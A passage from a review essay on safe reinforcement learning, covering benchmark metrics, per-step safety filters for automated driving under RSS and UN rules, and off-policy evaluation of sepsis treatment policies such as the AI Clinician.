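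Batch size is unlikely to explain this gap. CPO collects ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, so CPO has ten chances to produce a bad value and still scores lower. But the comparison rests on three training runs per method, and the ranking reverses for the finished policies. CPO's policies had an average cost of 8.3, above the task's limit of 5, while WCSAC's averaged 0.01. Both results matter to a designer who trains on a real machine.

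The new measure can also make an unsafe policy look good. TRPO with a multiplier had the lowest score in the last third of training, 0.19, because its robot took the shortest route, straight through the forbidden circle. The finished policy averaged nine unsafe steps per episode. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the score together with the total cost, which reveals this behaviour. Neither number gives the share of episodes that contain a violation.

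Episodes that end early can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose one robot exceeds the speed limit at every step and falls after 20 steps, while another runs for 1,000 steps and speeds during 30 of them. The first has a cost of 20 and meets the usual limit, while the second has a cost of 30 and fails. Eckel and colleagues found a milder case in Safety Gymnasium's hopping task. Early in training, TRPO with a multiplier had a lower total cost than another method, but its episodes were much shorter. As a fraction of episode length, TRPO's worst runs of violations were longer, at 0.85 against 0.76.

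GUARD, a benchmark that compares TRPO-based methods across many tasks and robots, also reports final costs and the cost rate, so its scores can hide the same differences.

### An early comparison aimed at zero cost

In 2023, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* that nobody had thoroughly compared model-free methods for learning zero-cost policies. They released SafeRL-Kit, a toolkit with six tasks and five methods. They limited the expected discounted cost from each visited state onwards to 0.1. Like a safety filter, this limit covers future steps, but it still applies to an average over possible futures.

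Safety Layer, one of the five methods, predicts the cost with a linear model and replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one predicted to be safe. Recovery RL switches to a separate policy when the predicted risk is too high. Two others use Lagrange multipliers, one with a single multiplier for the whole task and the other with a different multiplier for each state. The team's own method, Unrolling Safety Layer, trains with a large fixed penalty and then makes up to 20 small adjustments to each proposed action, stopping once its predicted cost is low enough. The table shows the share of unsafe steps after training on three of the tasks.

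| Method | Running with a speed limit | Safety Gym navigation | Driving in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 95% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Safety Layer | 12.7% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Recovery RL | 15.1% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| One multiplier | 27.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Multiplier for each state | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

On the Safety Gym task, the last three methods meet the usual standard of 2.5%, but none comes close to zero. Unrolling Safety Layer, the safest, earned less than half the reward of the unconstrained policy. The only task on which any method had no violations was a simple balancing task.

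These figures describe methods from 2023, and a team comparing its own method with others has more reason to tune its own than the others. The figures are also hard to compare with later results, because SB-TRPO's main safety measure is the share of episodes without a violation, whereas these figures count unsafe steps. A rate of 1.5% unsafe steps could mean a violation in almost every episode or in only a few.

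### What newer benchmarks change

Speed has improved the most. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. On three tasks that both benchmarks include, Safety Gymnasium reached at most 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and CRAX between 340,000 and about a million. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken close to a year in Safety Gymnasium.

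The extra speed let the team check how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. They trained each method 20 times on eight tasks and measured the uncertainty in the average final score. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. These figures apply to CRAX's own tasks, but they are a reason for caution about the experiments by Ray and colleagues and by Eckel and colleagues, which used three runs.

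CRAX has costs for touching or entering hazards, moving too fast, rising too high, putting a forbidden foot on the ground and leaving a permitted area. Some costs grow with the size of the violation. In one task, the cost is higher when a walker steps into the middle of a hazard than when it touches the edge. Such costs give the learner more information than a 0 or 1, but the learner still gets no signal before the walker enters the hazard.

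Tomilin and colleagues still call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, and their summary counts how often each method earns the highest reward among safe policies. A policy with an average cost of 24 therefore beats one that never commits a violation but earns slightly less reward. Ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, wins two of the 24 comparisons. On two of the easiest tasks, it stays within the limit anyway, so the limit doesn't test anything there.

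They also tested PPO with a multiplier under different limits. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by more than raising it to 35 increased it. This fits the evidence that learners use what the limit allows, and it shows that a stricter limit lowers the reward on these tasks.

CRAX also tests the assumption of perfect sensing. When the robots had to learn from camera images instead of sensor readings, no method learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, rewards fell and the methods had more trouble staying within the limit. A good score with idealised sensors is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform on a robot that has to find obstacles with a camera.

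*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) uses nine industrial planning problems instead of robots. In one, the learner switches power stations on and off to meet demand. Others involve blending liquids to a required quality or scheduling maintenance before compressors fail. Many decisions are discrete, so a small change in an action can make a plan impossible.

Because most of these problems have exact equations and no randomness, a conventional solver can find the best plan that satisfies every constraint. The navigation benchmarks have no such solution to compare against. Ramanujam and colleagues count a problem as solved if a method comes within 35% of the solver's reward and keeps its cost below 25. At least one method solved five of the eight problem versions they discuss in detail, but none solved the blending problem or two chemical plant scheduling problems.

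"Solved" is generous here, because the learner may have a cost of up to 25 while the solver violates no constraints. A cost of 25 also means different things across the suite, because it can combine excess stock, missed demand and an imbalance in a power grid. The simulator often corrects an impossible action, adds a cost for the correction and continues, whereas a real plant would need a separate safety system to do this.

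A third benchmark, safe-control-gym, suits control theorists better. Zhaocong Yuan and colleagues built it around a pole on a cart and drones. It gives the controller the equations of motion and lets researchers add repeatable disturbances to the control signals, the measurements and the machine's physical properties. Researchers can therefore compare filters with learners that have no model, and check what happens when a filter's model is wrong. The machines are simple, though, and the tasks don't include people or traffic.

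### Comparing algorithms is not certifying them

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that they were designed to compare algorithms, not to certify robots. Ray and colleagues describe their tasks as inspired by practical safety problems but not exact simulations of them. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), offers "a standardized method of comparing algorithms". The simplifications are useful for that purpose, because a difference between two methods' scores on the same artificial task shows something about the methods. Safety Gym was immediately useful in this way, as its results overturned CPO's early lead over Lagrangian methods.

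This is a good defence of the tasks, but the rankings are less stable than it suggests. On one circling task in Safety Gymnasium, Eckel and colleagues found that CPO averaged a cost of 13 and a reward of 36, while TRPO with a multiplier averaged a cost of 75 and a reward of 20. Ray and colleagues found the opposite on their tasks. In CRAX, changing one general PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three methods on the pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of the previous leader. A ranking from a few training runs with one set of parameters may reflect the tuning more than the method.

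The defence must also cover how people use the scores. OpenAI expected that developers might one day include such measures in their assessments and that governments might use them to create safety standards. A regulator who adopted the usual limit would approve policies that are in violation 2.5% of the time. Before a score could serve that purpose, a safety case would have to show that the simulated violations correspond to real harms and that the limit matches a tolerable risk. None of these benchmarks provides that argument.

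### What a benchmark for per-step safety would have to report

The basic figure would be the share of episodes with any violation, reported with the number of episodes tested. Tomilin and colleagues test each finished policy on 128 episodes. If none had a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Eckel and colleagues used ten test episodes on Safety Gymnasium, where the true rate could be as high as 26% under the same assumption.

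Collecting better evidence in a simulator would take little time. By the 3/n rule, bounding the violation rate at one in 10,000 episodes takes 30,000 episodes without a violation. At 1,000 steps each, that is 30 million steps, or half a minute of simulation at CRAX's top speed. Safety Gymnasium, at 3,000 steps per second, would need less than three hours. Trained policies usually fail well before 30,000 episodes, so testing could often stop much earlier, at the first violation.

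When violations occur, the benchmark should report how large the worst one was and how long the longest run of violations lasted. It should also separate avoidable violations from unavoidable ones. The designers could exclude starting states from which a violation is certain, or calculate whether any sequence of actions would have prevented each collision.

A fair comparison would also list what each method received in advance, such as a model, a safe starting policy or bounds on disturbances. A filter that uses the simulator to predict the future has an advantage over a learner that starts with none of these. The count of training violations should include those that occur while training any fallback policy. Oh and colleagues left these violations out.

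The most informative test of a method with a hard guarantee would change the simulator without updating the filter. Researchers could weaken the simulated brakes, first by an amount that the filter's model allows for and then by more. Any violation in the first case would reveal an error in the proof or the code. The second case would show whether safety declines gradually or abruptly when the assumptions fail.

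Decision time also matters, because a filter that responds too late can't prevent an unsafe action. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.5 milliseconds per action for Unrolling Safety Layer and 0.5 for an unconstrained policy. The 2.5 milliseconds is fast enough for most robots, but a simulator that pauses while each action is computed would give the same safety score to a filter that took a full second.

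## Whether driving rules can be written as limits on each step

Driving should suit per-step checks better than most other uses of reinforcement learning, because a car can measure distance and speed many times a second, engineers understand the physics of braking, and traffic law already forbids the most dangerous actions. But a car cannot control other drivers, so any limit on each step depends on assumptions about how they will behave.

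### Crashes that no car can prevent

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describe a car surrounded by other vehicles on a wide motorway. If one of them swerves, the car has nowhere to go, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. The researchers therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others, rather than one that is never in an accident.

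Researchers commonly weaken the requirement in two ways. Roboticists call a vehicle *passively safe* if it is always stationary when a collision happens. (Car makers use "passive safety" for seat belts and airbags.) This suits a slow robot in a corridor, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard. *Legal safety* suits traffic better. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, define it as safety on the assumption that other road users obey traffic law.

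A filter's model needs a bound on other people's behaviour, and legal safety provides one. For example, the assumption that oncoming drivers stay in their lane allows the car to use a two-way road. However, a crash caused by someone else's offence, which hurts the passengers just as much as any other, no longer violates the guarantee.

### A minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this idea into formulas in their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care not to harm others. It has five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. The last rule applies even when someone else would be to blame for the accident.

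The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose a car travels at speed v behind another at speed u. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, at B, and stops after u²/2B. The rear car starts to brake only after a response time ρ. Until then it may still be accelerating, at up to a, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b or harder and needs at most another (v + aρ)²/2b to stop. The gap must cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

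d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B,

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping points is enough when b is smaller than B. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

For two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, possible acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and the other car's braking of 8 m/s², the distance is

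10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m,

or about two seconds of driving.

The gap can fall below this distance without a crash, for example when the front car starts to brake. Under RSS, this counts as a dangerous situation. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must afterward brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over these dangerous periods that a car following the rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous movement, to confirm the result for motion along a lane. The same project translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

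When many vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each one and obeys the strictest. This works because the rules cannot contradict each other. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the rule to brake for the car in front.

### How the assumed values decide the distance

The proof holds for any values of the parameters, but the distance depends heavily on them. The table changes one value of the example at a time.

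| Assumption | Minimum distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Values of the example | 40.4 m |
| Own car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 12.8 m |
| Own car does not accelerate during the response time | 35.0 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

Larger following distances reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are 5 m long and travel at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour with gaps of 40.4 m and about 1,000 with gaps of 65.4 m.

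Smaller distances make it more likely that someone will break the assumptions. Suppose the rear car keeps 40.4 m, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car was accelerating during its response time, it hits the front car at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h. If it was holding its speed, it stops with less than half a metre to spare. The rear car cannot find the right value of B by measuring, because it cannot tell how good the front car's brakes are.

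Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. A robotic car could have a shorter response time than a human driver, and the values could change on wet or icy roads. Leaving this to regulators is reasonable, since how to balance traffic flow against risk is a public choice. But the mathematical guarantee of safety then depends on a political decision about what other drivers may do.

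### Reachability checks in city traffic

A car at a junction needs many rules besides a following distance. Althoff's group in Munich uses set-based reachability analysis to keep the car away from every place that other vehicles could reach, instead of writing a formula for each situation.

Krasowski and two colleagues tested such a filter on nearly 5,000 traffic scenarios recorded by drones at three junctions in Aachen. They removed one vehicle from each recording and had the learner drive from that vehicle's starting point to its destination. The learner could choose a new manoeuvre every 0.4 seconds from 63 combinations of lane, direction and acceleration, and the filter masked the unsafe ones.

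One part of the filter checked the distances to vehicles in the car's own lane and in the lane it was going to enter. The other part calculated when crossing traffic could first reach the area where the two paths cross, and ruled out any manoeuvre that would have the car in that area at or after that time. Every permitted manoeuvre also had to leave room for an emergency manoeuvre, either full braking or accelerating out of the junction and then braking.

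The team trained four versions for 500,000 steps each and tested them on the 30% of scenarios held back from training. Each cell gives the share of drives that reached the destination, then the share in which the car caused a collision.

| Checks | First crossroads | Second crossroads | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 4.1% | 44%, 7.2% | 75%, 1.4% |
| Lanes only | 76%, 1.9% | 55%, 4.6% | 71%, 2.4% |
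| Crossing traffic only | 43%, 4.5% | 30%, 4.9% | 52%, 2.4% |
| Both | 30%, 0% | 25%, 0% | 29%, 0% |

Only the full filter eliminated collisions. The unfiltered learner still crashed, even though the penalty for a collision was as large as the reward for arriving. But the full filter cut the arrival rate by 19 to 46 percentage points. Krasowski's team blame conservative assumptions and expect adding traffic rules, such as right of way, to help.

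The zero-collision results also come from an unusually simple city. The team left out pedestrians and cyclists, gave the car the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and assumed that nothing blocked its view. They also excluded scenarios that began in an unsafe state and a fourth junction, where the filtered car mostly stood still because the model had no traffic lights or signs. By the 3/n rule, about 1,450 test drives without a collision would by themselves show only that the collision rate is below roughly one in 480, so any stronger claim depends on the proof and its assumptions.

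### Reachability checks on the motorway

A filter reduces performance less on the motorway, where all the traffic moves in the same direction. Wang and Althoff trained a learner on 40-second scenarios recorded on German motorways. The learner planned two seconds ahead, and the filter changed each plan to the closest safe one, which also had to end in a state from which the car could stay safe indefinitely. Without the filter, the car crashed or left the road in almost every run during the first third of training. With the filter, it never caused a collision or left the road, and the learner improved much faster. Wang and Althoff report no loss in final performance.

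The filter predicts the motion of other vehicles by assuming that each one cannot exceed a maximum acceleration, stays in the lanes open to it and close to the speed limit, and in certain positions keeps a safe distance from the learner's car. When a vehicle breaks one of these assumptions, the filter relaxes or drops that assumption.

They also show why a simpler worst case can fail. An earlier filter based on control barrier functions assumed that the vehicles ahead might brake as hard as possible in their own lanes. This worked for 0.4 seconds, but over a full second it missed a car that changed lanes. The car caused more collisions as its plans got longer under the earlier filter, but none under the new one. RSS has separate rules for sideways movement because other drivers can do more dangerous things than brake hard.

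Three of the results are less encouraging:

- The filter could not find a safe plan along the lane at the start of 16% of the 2,816 scenarios, so Wang and Althoff removed these before training. Some of the recorded drivers were probably closer to other cars than the filter would allow.
- When the car chose its actions at random behind the filter, other vehicles hit it in 11.5% of all scenarios. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and could not react to it, so real drivers would probably have avoided some of these crashes. But legal safety counts none of them as a failure.
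- The filter took 473 milliseconds on average, while the car needed a new plan every 400. Wang and Althoff expect faster code to reduce this.

### Faults, blind spots and unknown situations

Two international standards cover much of what the proofs leave out. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor wire or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still control the car. The rating determines how strictly they must develop the software and how rarely the hardware may fail.

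A per-step proof assumes that the filter runs correctly, so it depends on the kind of protection against faults that ISO 26262 covers. If the processor freezes for a second at 20 m/s, the car travels 20 m without a check. But ISO 26262 does not address whether 40 m is the right following distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with no faults can still crash into everything if its driving logic is bad.

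ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, or a driver may misuse a system in a way its makers could have foreseen. The standard requires developers to find the conditions that trigger such hazards, then improve the system or restrict where it operates. They must also look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

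A safety filter helps in known situations but does little in unknown ones. For example, its calculations leave out any object that the perception system misses. Smaller perception errors can also cause a crash. If the sensor overestimates distances by 10%, a car that seems to be 40.4 m behind the one in front is really 36.7 m behind. In the worst case that RSS allows for, it crashes at 5.4 m/s.

The formula does at least give the distance from which a car's perception system must recognise an obstacle. For a stationary obstacle, u is zero, and the distance is 65 m at 20 m/s and about 190 m at 130 km/h. Engineers can test a detector against these distances more easily than they can test whether a car is "safe".

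It is harder to show that the detector is reliable enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a human driver's risk of a fatal accident is one in a million per hour, and argue that people will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that on the road would take around 30 billion miles. They want at least two independent sensor systems to detect every object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough.

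The arithmetic is plausible. If each of two systems makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, and their errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that error rate for each system takes just under 100,000 error-free hours. The independence assumption is weak, because fog or heavy rain can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

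Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that simulation can replace road testing. A simulator may accurately predict one policy's accident rate but be wrong about another's, because the second policy might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody modelled. Their objection applies especially to reinforcement learning, since training searches for whatever behaviour scores well in the simulator.

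### What the new UN rules demand

UN Regulation 157 already covers a narrower kind of automation: systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It requires such a system to hand over to the driver safely and to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond, according to the text in the legal database Lexploria. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties.

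The new rules cover systems that do all the driving within stated conditions. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026. The rules come in two texts with much the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt it.

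The binding text, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to apply within about a month of the vote. The law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the US government will not turn the UN text into national regulations (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

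Sidley quotes the draft's central requirement: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". This is close to legal safety, and a filter with a proof could be strong evidence that a system meets it. The draft also requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. It sets no numerical limits for any of these requirements.

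The rules also require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, which takes more than avoiding collisions. In the motorway experiment, a car that chose its actions at random behind a sound filter caused no collisions, but it would not count as a careful driver. Draft guidance in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose and explain how they define a careful driver, and does not presume that any one method is better.

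Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system, record data in every vehicle, and monitor and report on performance after launch. No proof about single steps can replace these duties, but monitoring can reveal false assumptions behind a proof. For example, if front cars are recorded braking at 9 m/s² and the filter assumes at most 8, the manufacturer knows to raise the assumed maximum.

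Assigning blame also takes work. *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society SAE, would require manufacturers to investigate the root cause of any collision during their road tests. If the driving system had played a part, they would have to show before approval that they had fixed the problem. Such an investigation has to determine which driver broke which rule, and a legal-safety proof presupposes the answer.

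### A learned planner behind a separate safety layer

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also describe how to combine learning with fixed rules in a car. Their planner uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of options such as "overtake the car on your left". It compares at most 10,000 paths for each decision, however far ahead it plans. RSS determines which paths are safe, and the planner uses its learned estimates to choose among those for progress and comfort.

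This safety layer depends on perception. RSS needs a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds, which a conventional system produces before it plans. An *end-to-end* system uses a single neural network for everything from perception to the driving decision, and may never produce such a list. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. In its paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan cites the difficulty of seeing how these systems make decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident.

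A safety layer could address part of Japan's concern, because it can check the path the network proposes without explaining how the network chose it. To do so, the layer needs its own way of locating other road users. If it takes its list of objects from the same network, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses. The layer's independence therefore depends on its sensors and the software that interprets them.

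### How the four positions fare on the road

A limit on an average fits the public's demand for safety better than its critics allow. "As safe as a careful human" and "one death in a billion hours" both describe accident rates over many drives. But a learner can't train on such rare events. If there were one fatal accident in a million hours and the learner made a decision every 0.4 seconds, it would meet one such accident in about nine billion decisions. It has to learn from more frequent warning signs, such as following too closely. A European Commission paper of October 2026 found that following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That makes it a useful warning sign, but a learner could stay within a limit on following distance and still crash.

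The case for safety filters is strongest here, since the filtered cars in both Munich studies caused no collisions. In the city, better right-of-way rules would probably help the filtered car more than a better learning algorithm would.

Learning the limits from data can work for the car itself, because a test car can measure its own braking by starting with wide margins and reducing them. It cannot run the same experiment on other drivers, and recordings show only how hard people have braked so far. Somebody still has to choose B, and a confidence interval for ordinary braking provides little information about the rare driver who brakes much harder.

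Regulators have sided with the safety engineers by making the safety case the centre of the new UN rules. But under these rules, each manufacturer has to justify its own numbers. Two companies could submit the same proof with different assumptions about their own brakes, so that one keeps 40 m from the car in front and the other 13 m. The assessor would then have to decide whether the evidence about the brakes supports the shorter distance.

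## Whether treatment decisions allow guarantees at each step

Treating a patient in intensive care is also a series of decisions in which one error can kill. The main test case for reinforcement learning in medicine is sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and keep adjusting both. Nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient, so the problem is a good candidate for reinforcement learning, but this also makes it hard to prove that a treatment policy is safe.

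### What a patient lacks that a car has

A car's safety filter predicts every state the car could reach after an action. No verified model does this for a septic patient, whose response to treatment depends on age, other illnesses and the infection. Bounds on that response wide enough to cover every patient would probably rule out every dose, including zero.

Harm can also appear late. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that too much fluid can build up in the tissues and later damage organs. A safety check for a car that can stop in four seconds needs to cover only those four seconds, but designers often judge a sepsis policy by whether patients are alive after 90 days. Treatment also has no equivalent of bringing the car to a standstill, since stopping both drugs isn't safe for a patient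 whose blood pressure is falling.

Medical records leave out some of what doctors notice. Suppose a doctor gives more vasopressor because the patient's skin looks mottled, and the patient dies. A learner trained only on the dose and the death may attribute the death to the drug. Statisticians call the patient's unrecorded condition a *confounder* because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. The learner cannot test the drug's effect by giving patients random doses, so researchers train policies on records of past treatment.

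*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists two constraints for medicine: a per-step limit on the dose, doseₜ ≤ d_max, and a limit on the probability of death or another critical failure, P(failure) ≤ δ. A computer can enforce the dose limit on any policy by refusing larger doses. Enforcing the limit on failures requires knowing how doses affect the patient, which the records may not reveal.

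### Estimating results from past decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how patients would have fared under a new policy, using only the decisions that clinicians actually made. The usual method, *importance sampling*, gives each patient's record the weight

w = product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_clin(aₜ | sₜ).

The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment aₜ in state sₜ, and the denominator is the probability that clinicians would. The policy's estimated value is the average over all patients of w times the outcome score.

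Suppose clinicians give a low dose in one case out of five, and a new policy always gives a low dose. Over two decisions, a record with two low doses gets a weight of 5 × 5 = 25, and every other record gets zero. Only about four records in 100 therefore affect the estimated death rate, which is 25% if one of those four patients died and zero if none did.

Longer treatments make this much worse. If the policy and the clinicians agree half the time over 20 independent decisions, about one record in a million matches the policy at every decision. With enough data the method would give the right answer if the records included every confounder, but no hospital has that many patients.

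In a study of 19,275 sepsis patients, Gottesman and colleagues set aside 3,855 for testing. On average, only 25 of the test patients counted toward the evaluation of the learned policy. Even for a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 counted. If five of 25 patients die, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from about 7% to 41%, which is too wide to tell a good policy from a dangerous one.

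The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a short record contains fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's. The basic estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted versions, which divide by the sum of the weights, gave plausible values but introduced bias. One of them ranked a policy of never treating patients above all the others. The only records that match such a policy come from patients whom doctors considered well enough to go without either drug.

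An alternative is to learn a model of the patient from the records and test the policy on it. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which weighted importance sampling and a learned model both rated a policy too highly, and the policy performed poorly when researchers ran it in a sepsis simulator. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025) nevertheless relies on a learned model, because its data on patients coming off heart-support devices are too sparse for importance sampling. Its training method sensibly steers the policy away from situations that are rare in the data, but the policy's score still depends on how accurately the model simulates patients.

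Larger databases do not remove confounding. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examined treatments to prevent blood clots in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Sicker patients tend to receive more aggressive treatment and still do worse, so an ordinary analysis makes the treatment look harmful. In reinforcement learning, the final reward also reflects this difference in severity, and the paper found that this made the learned policy look better than it was. A standard test for hidden confounders missed the problem because it does not examine the reward.

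### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American hospital. The system used 48 measurements to assign patients to one of 750 states, and every four hours it chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It received a reward of 100 if the patient survived and a penalty of 100 if the patient died.

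The team built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on its estimated value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. The AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. Ignoring discounting, those scores correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Such a large improvement from adjusting two treatments is suspicious, especially since the paper notes that attempts to develop new treatments to reduce sepsis deaths had failed for 10 to 15 years.

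The paper's other evidence was that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched the system's. Gottesman and colleagues had already shown that this kind of comparison can mislead. They plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy of never treating, and all three curves had the same U shape. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the largest gaps occur in the patients most likely to die. Komorowski and two other creators of the AI Clinician co-wrote the Gottesman paper.

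Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the system more directly in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They observed that in the original results, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They also argued that the evaluation ignores the hardest cases, because when a policy differs from the doctors on how to treat a patient who died, that patient gets almost no weight and the death barely lowers the policy's score. In their re-creation of the system, the policy recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

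Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug policy scores well because its evaluation uses only the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy could not be benefiting from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This explains the zero-drug policy's score but does not make the estimate for their own policy reliable. It shows that patient selection can inflate a policy's score, and recommending more of one drug rules out only the simplest form of that bias.

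The reply is more convincing about the re-created policy. Jeter and colleagues built a different system, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. One patient's chart is also weak evidence, and that patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for over ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances.

The two teams also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to earn some reward for keeping blood pressure up, because the drugs act on it directly. They added that four-hour averages can hide a collapse and a recovery, so a patient given vasopressors can appear in the learner's data to have had normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse, but defended survival as the goal. In earlier trials, treatments that improved short-term measurements had sometimes reduced survival. A per-step constraint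 that keeps every measurement in the normal range could therefore make patients worse off.

Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that, as a safeguard, the system could not choose treatments that were rare in the records. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the treatment the system selected more than 5% of the time. The restriction keeps the policy close to known practice, but 5% agreement is far too little for evaluation, because at that rate only one record in 8,000 would match the policy over three decisions. The team accepted that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and needed testing with real patients.

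Restricting the choices further is still a common approach. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to imitate doctors' doses, sample several of its suggestions and use a separate network to pick the most promising one. On held-out patients from the same hospital database, the policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). This is still an off-policy estimate, and Pei and colleagues warn that its weights can be concentrated on a few patients. They also acknowledge that staying close to the doctors' choices does not ensure that the records cover every dose the policy selects.

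### When to start vasopressin

A narrower question makes the evidence easier to judge. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. Each hour, the policy decided only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose, so the learner received feedback throughout treatment.

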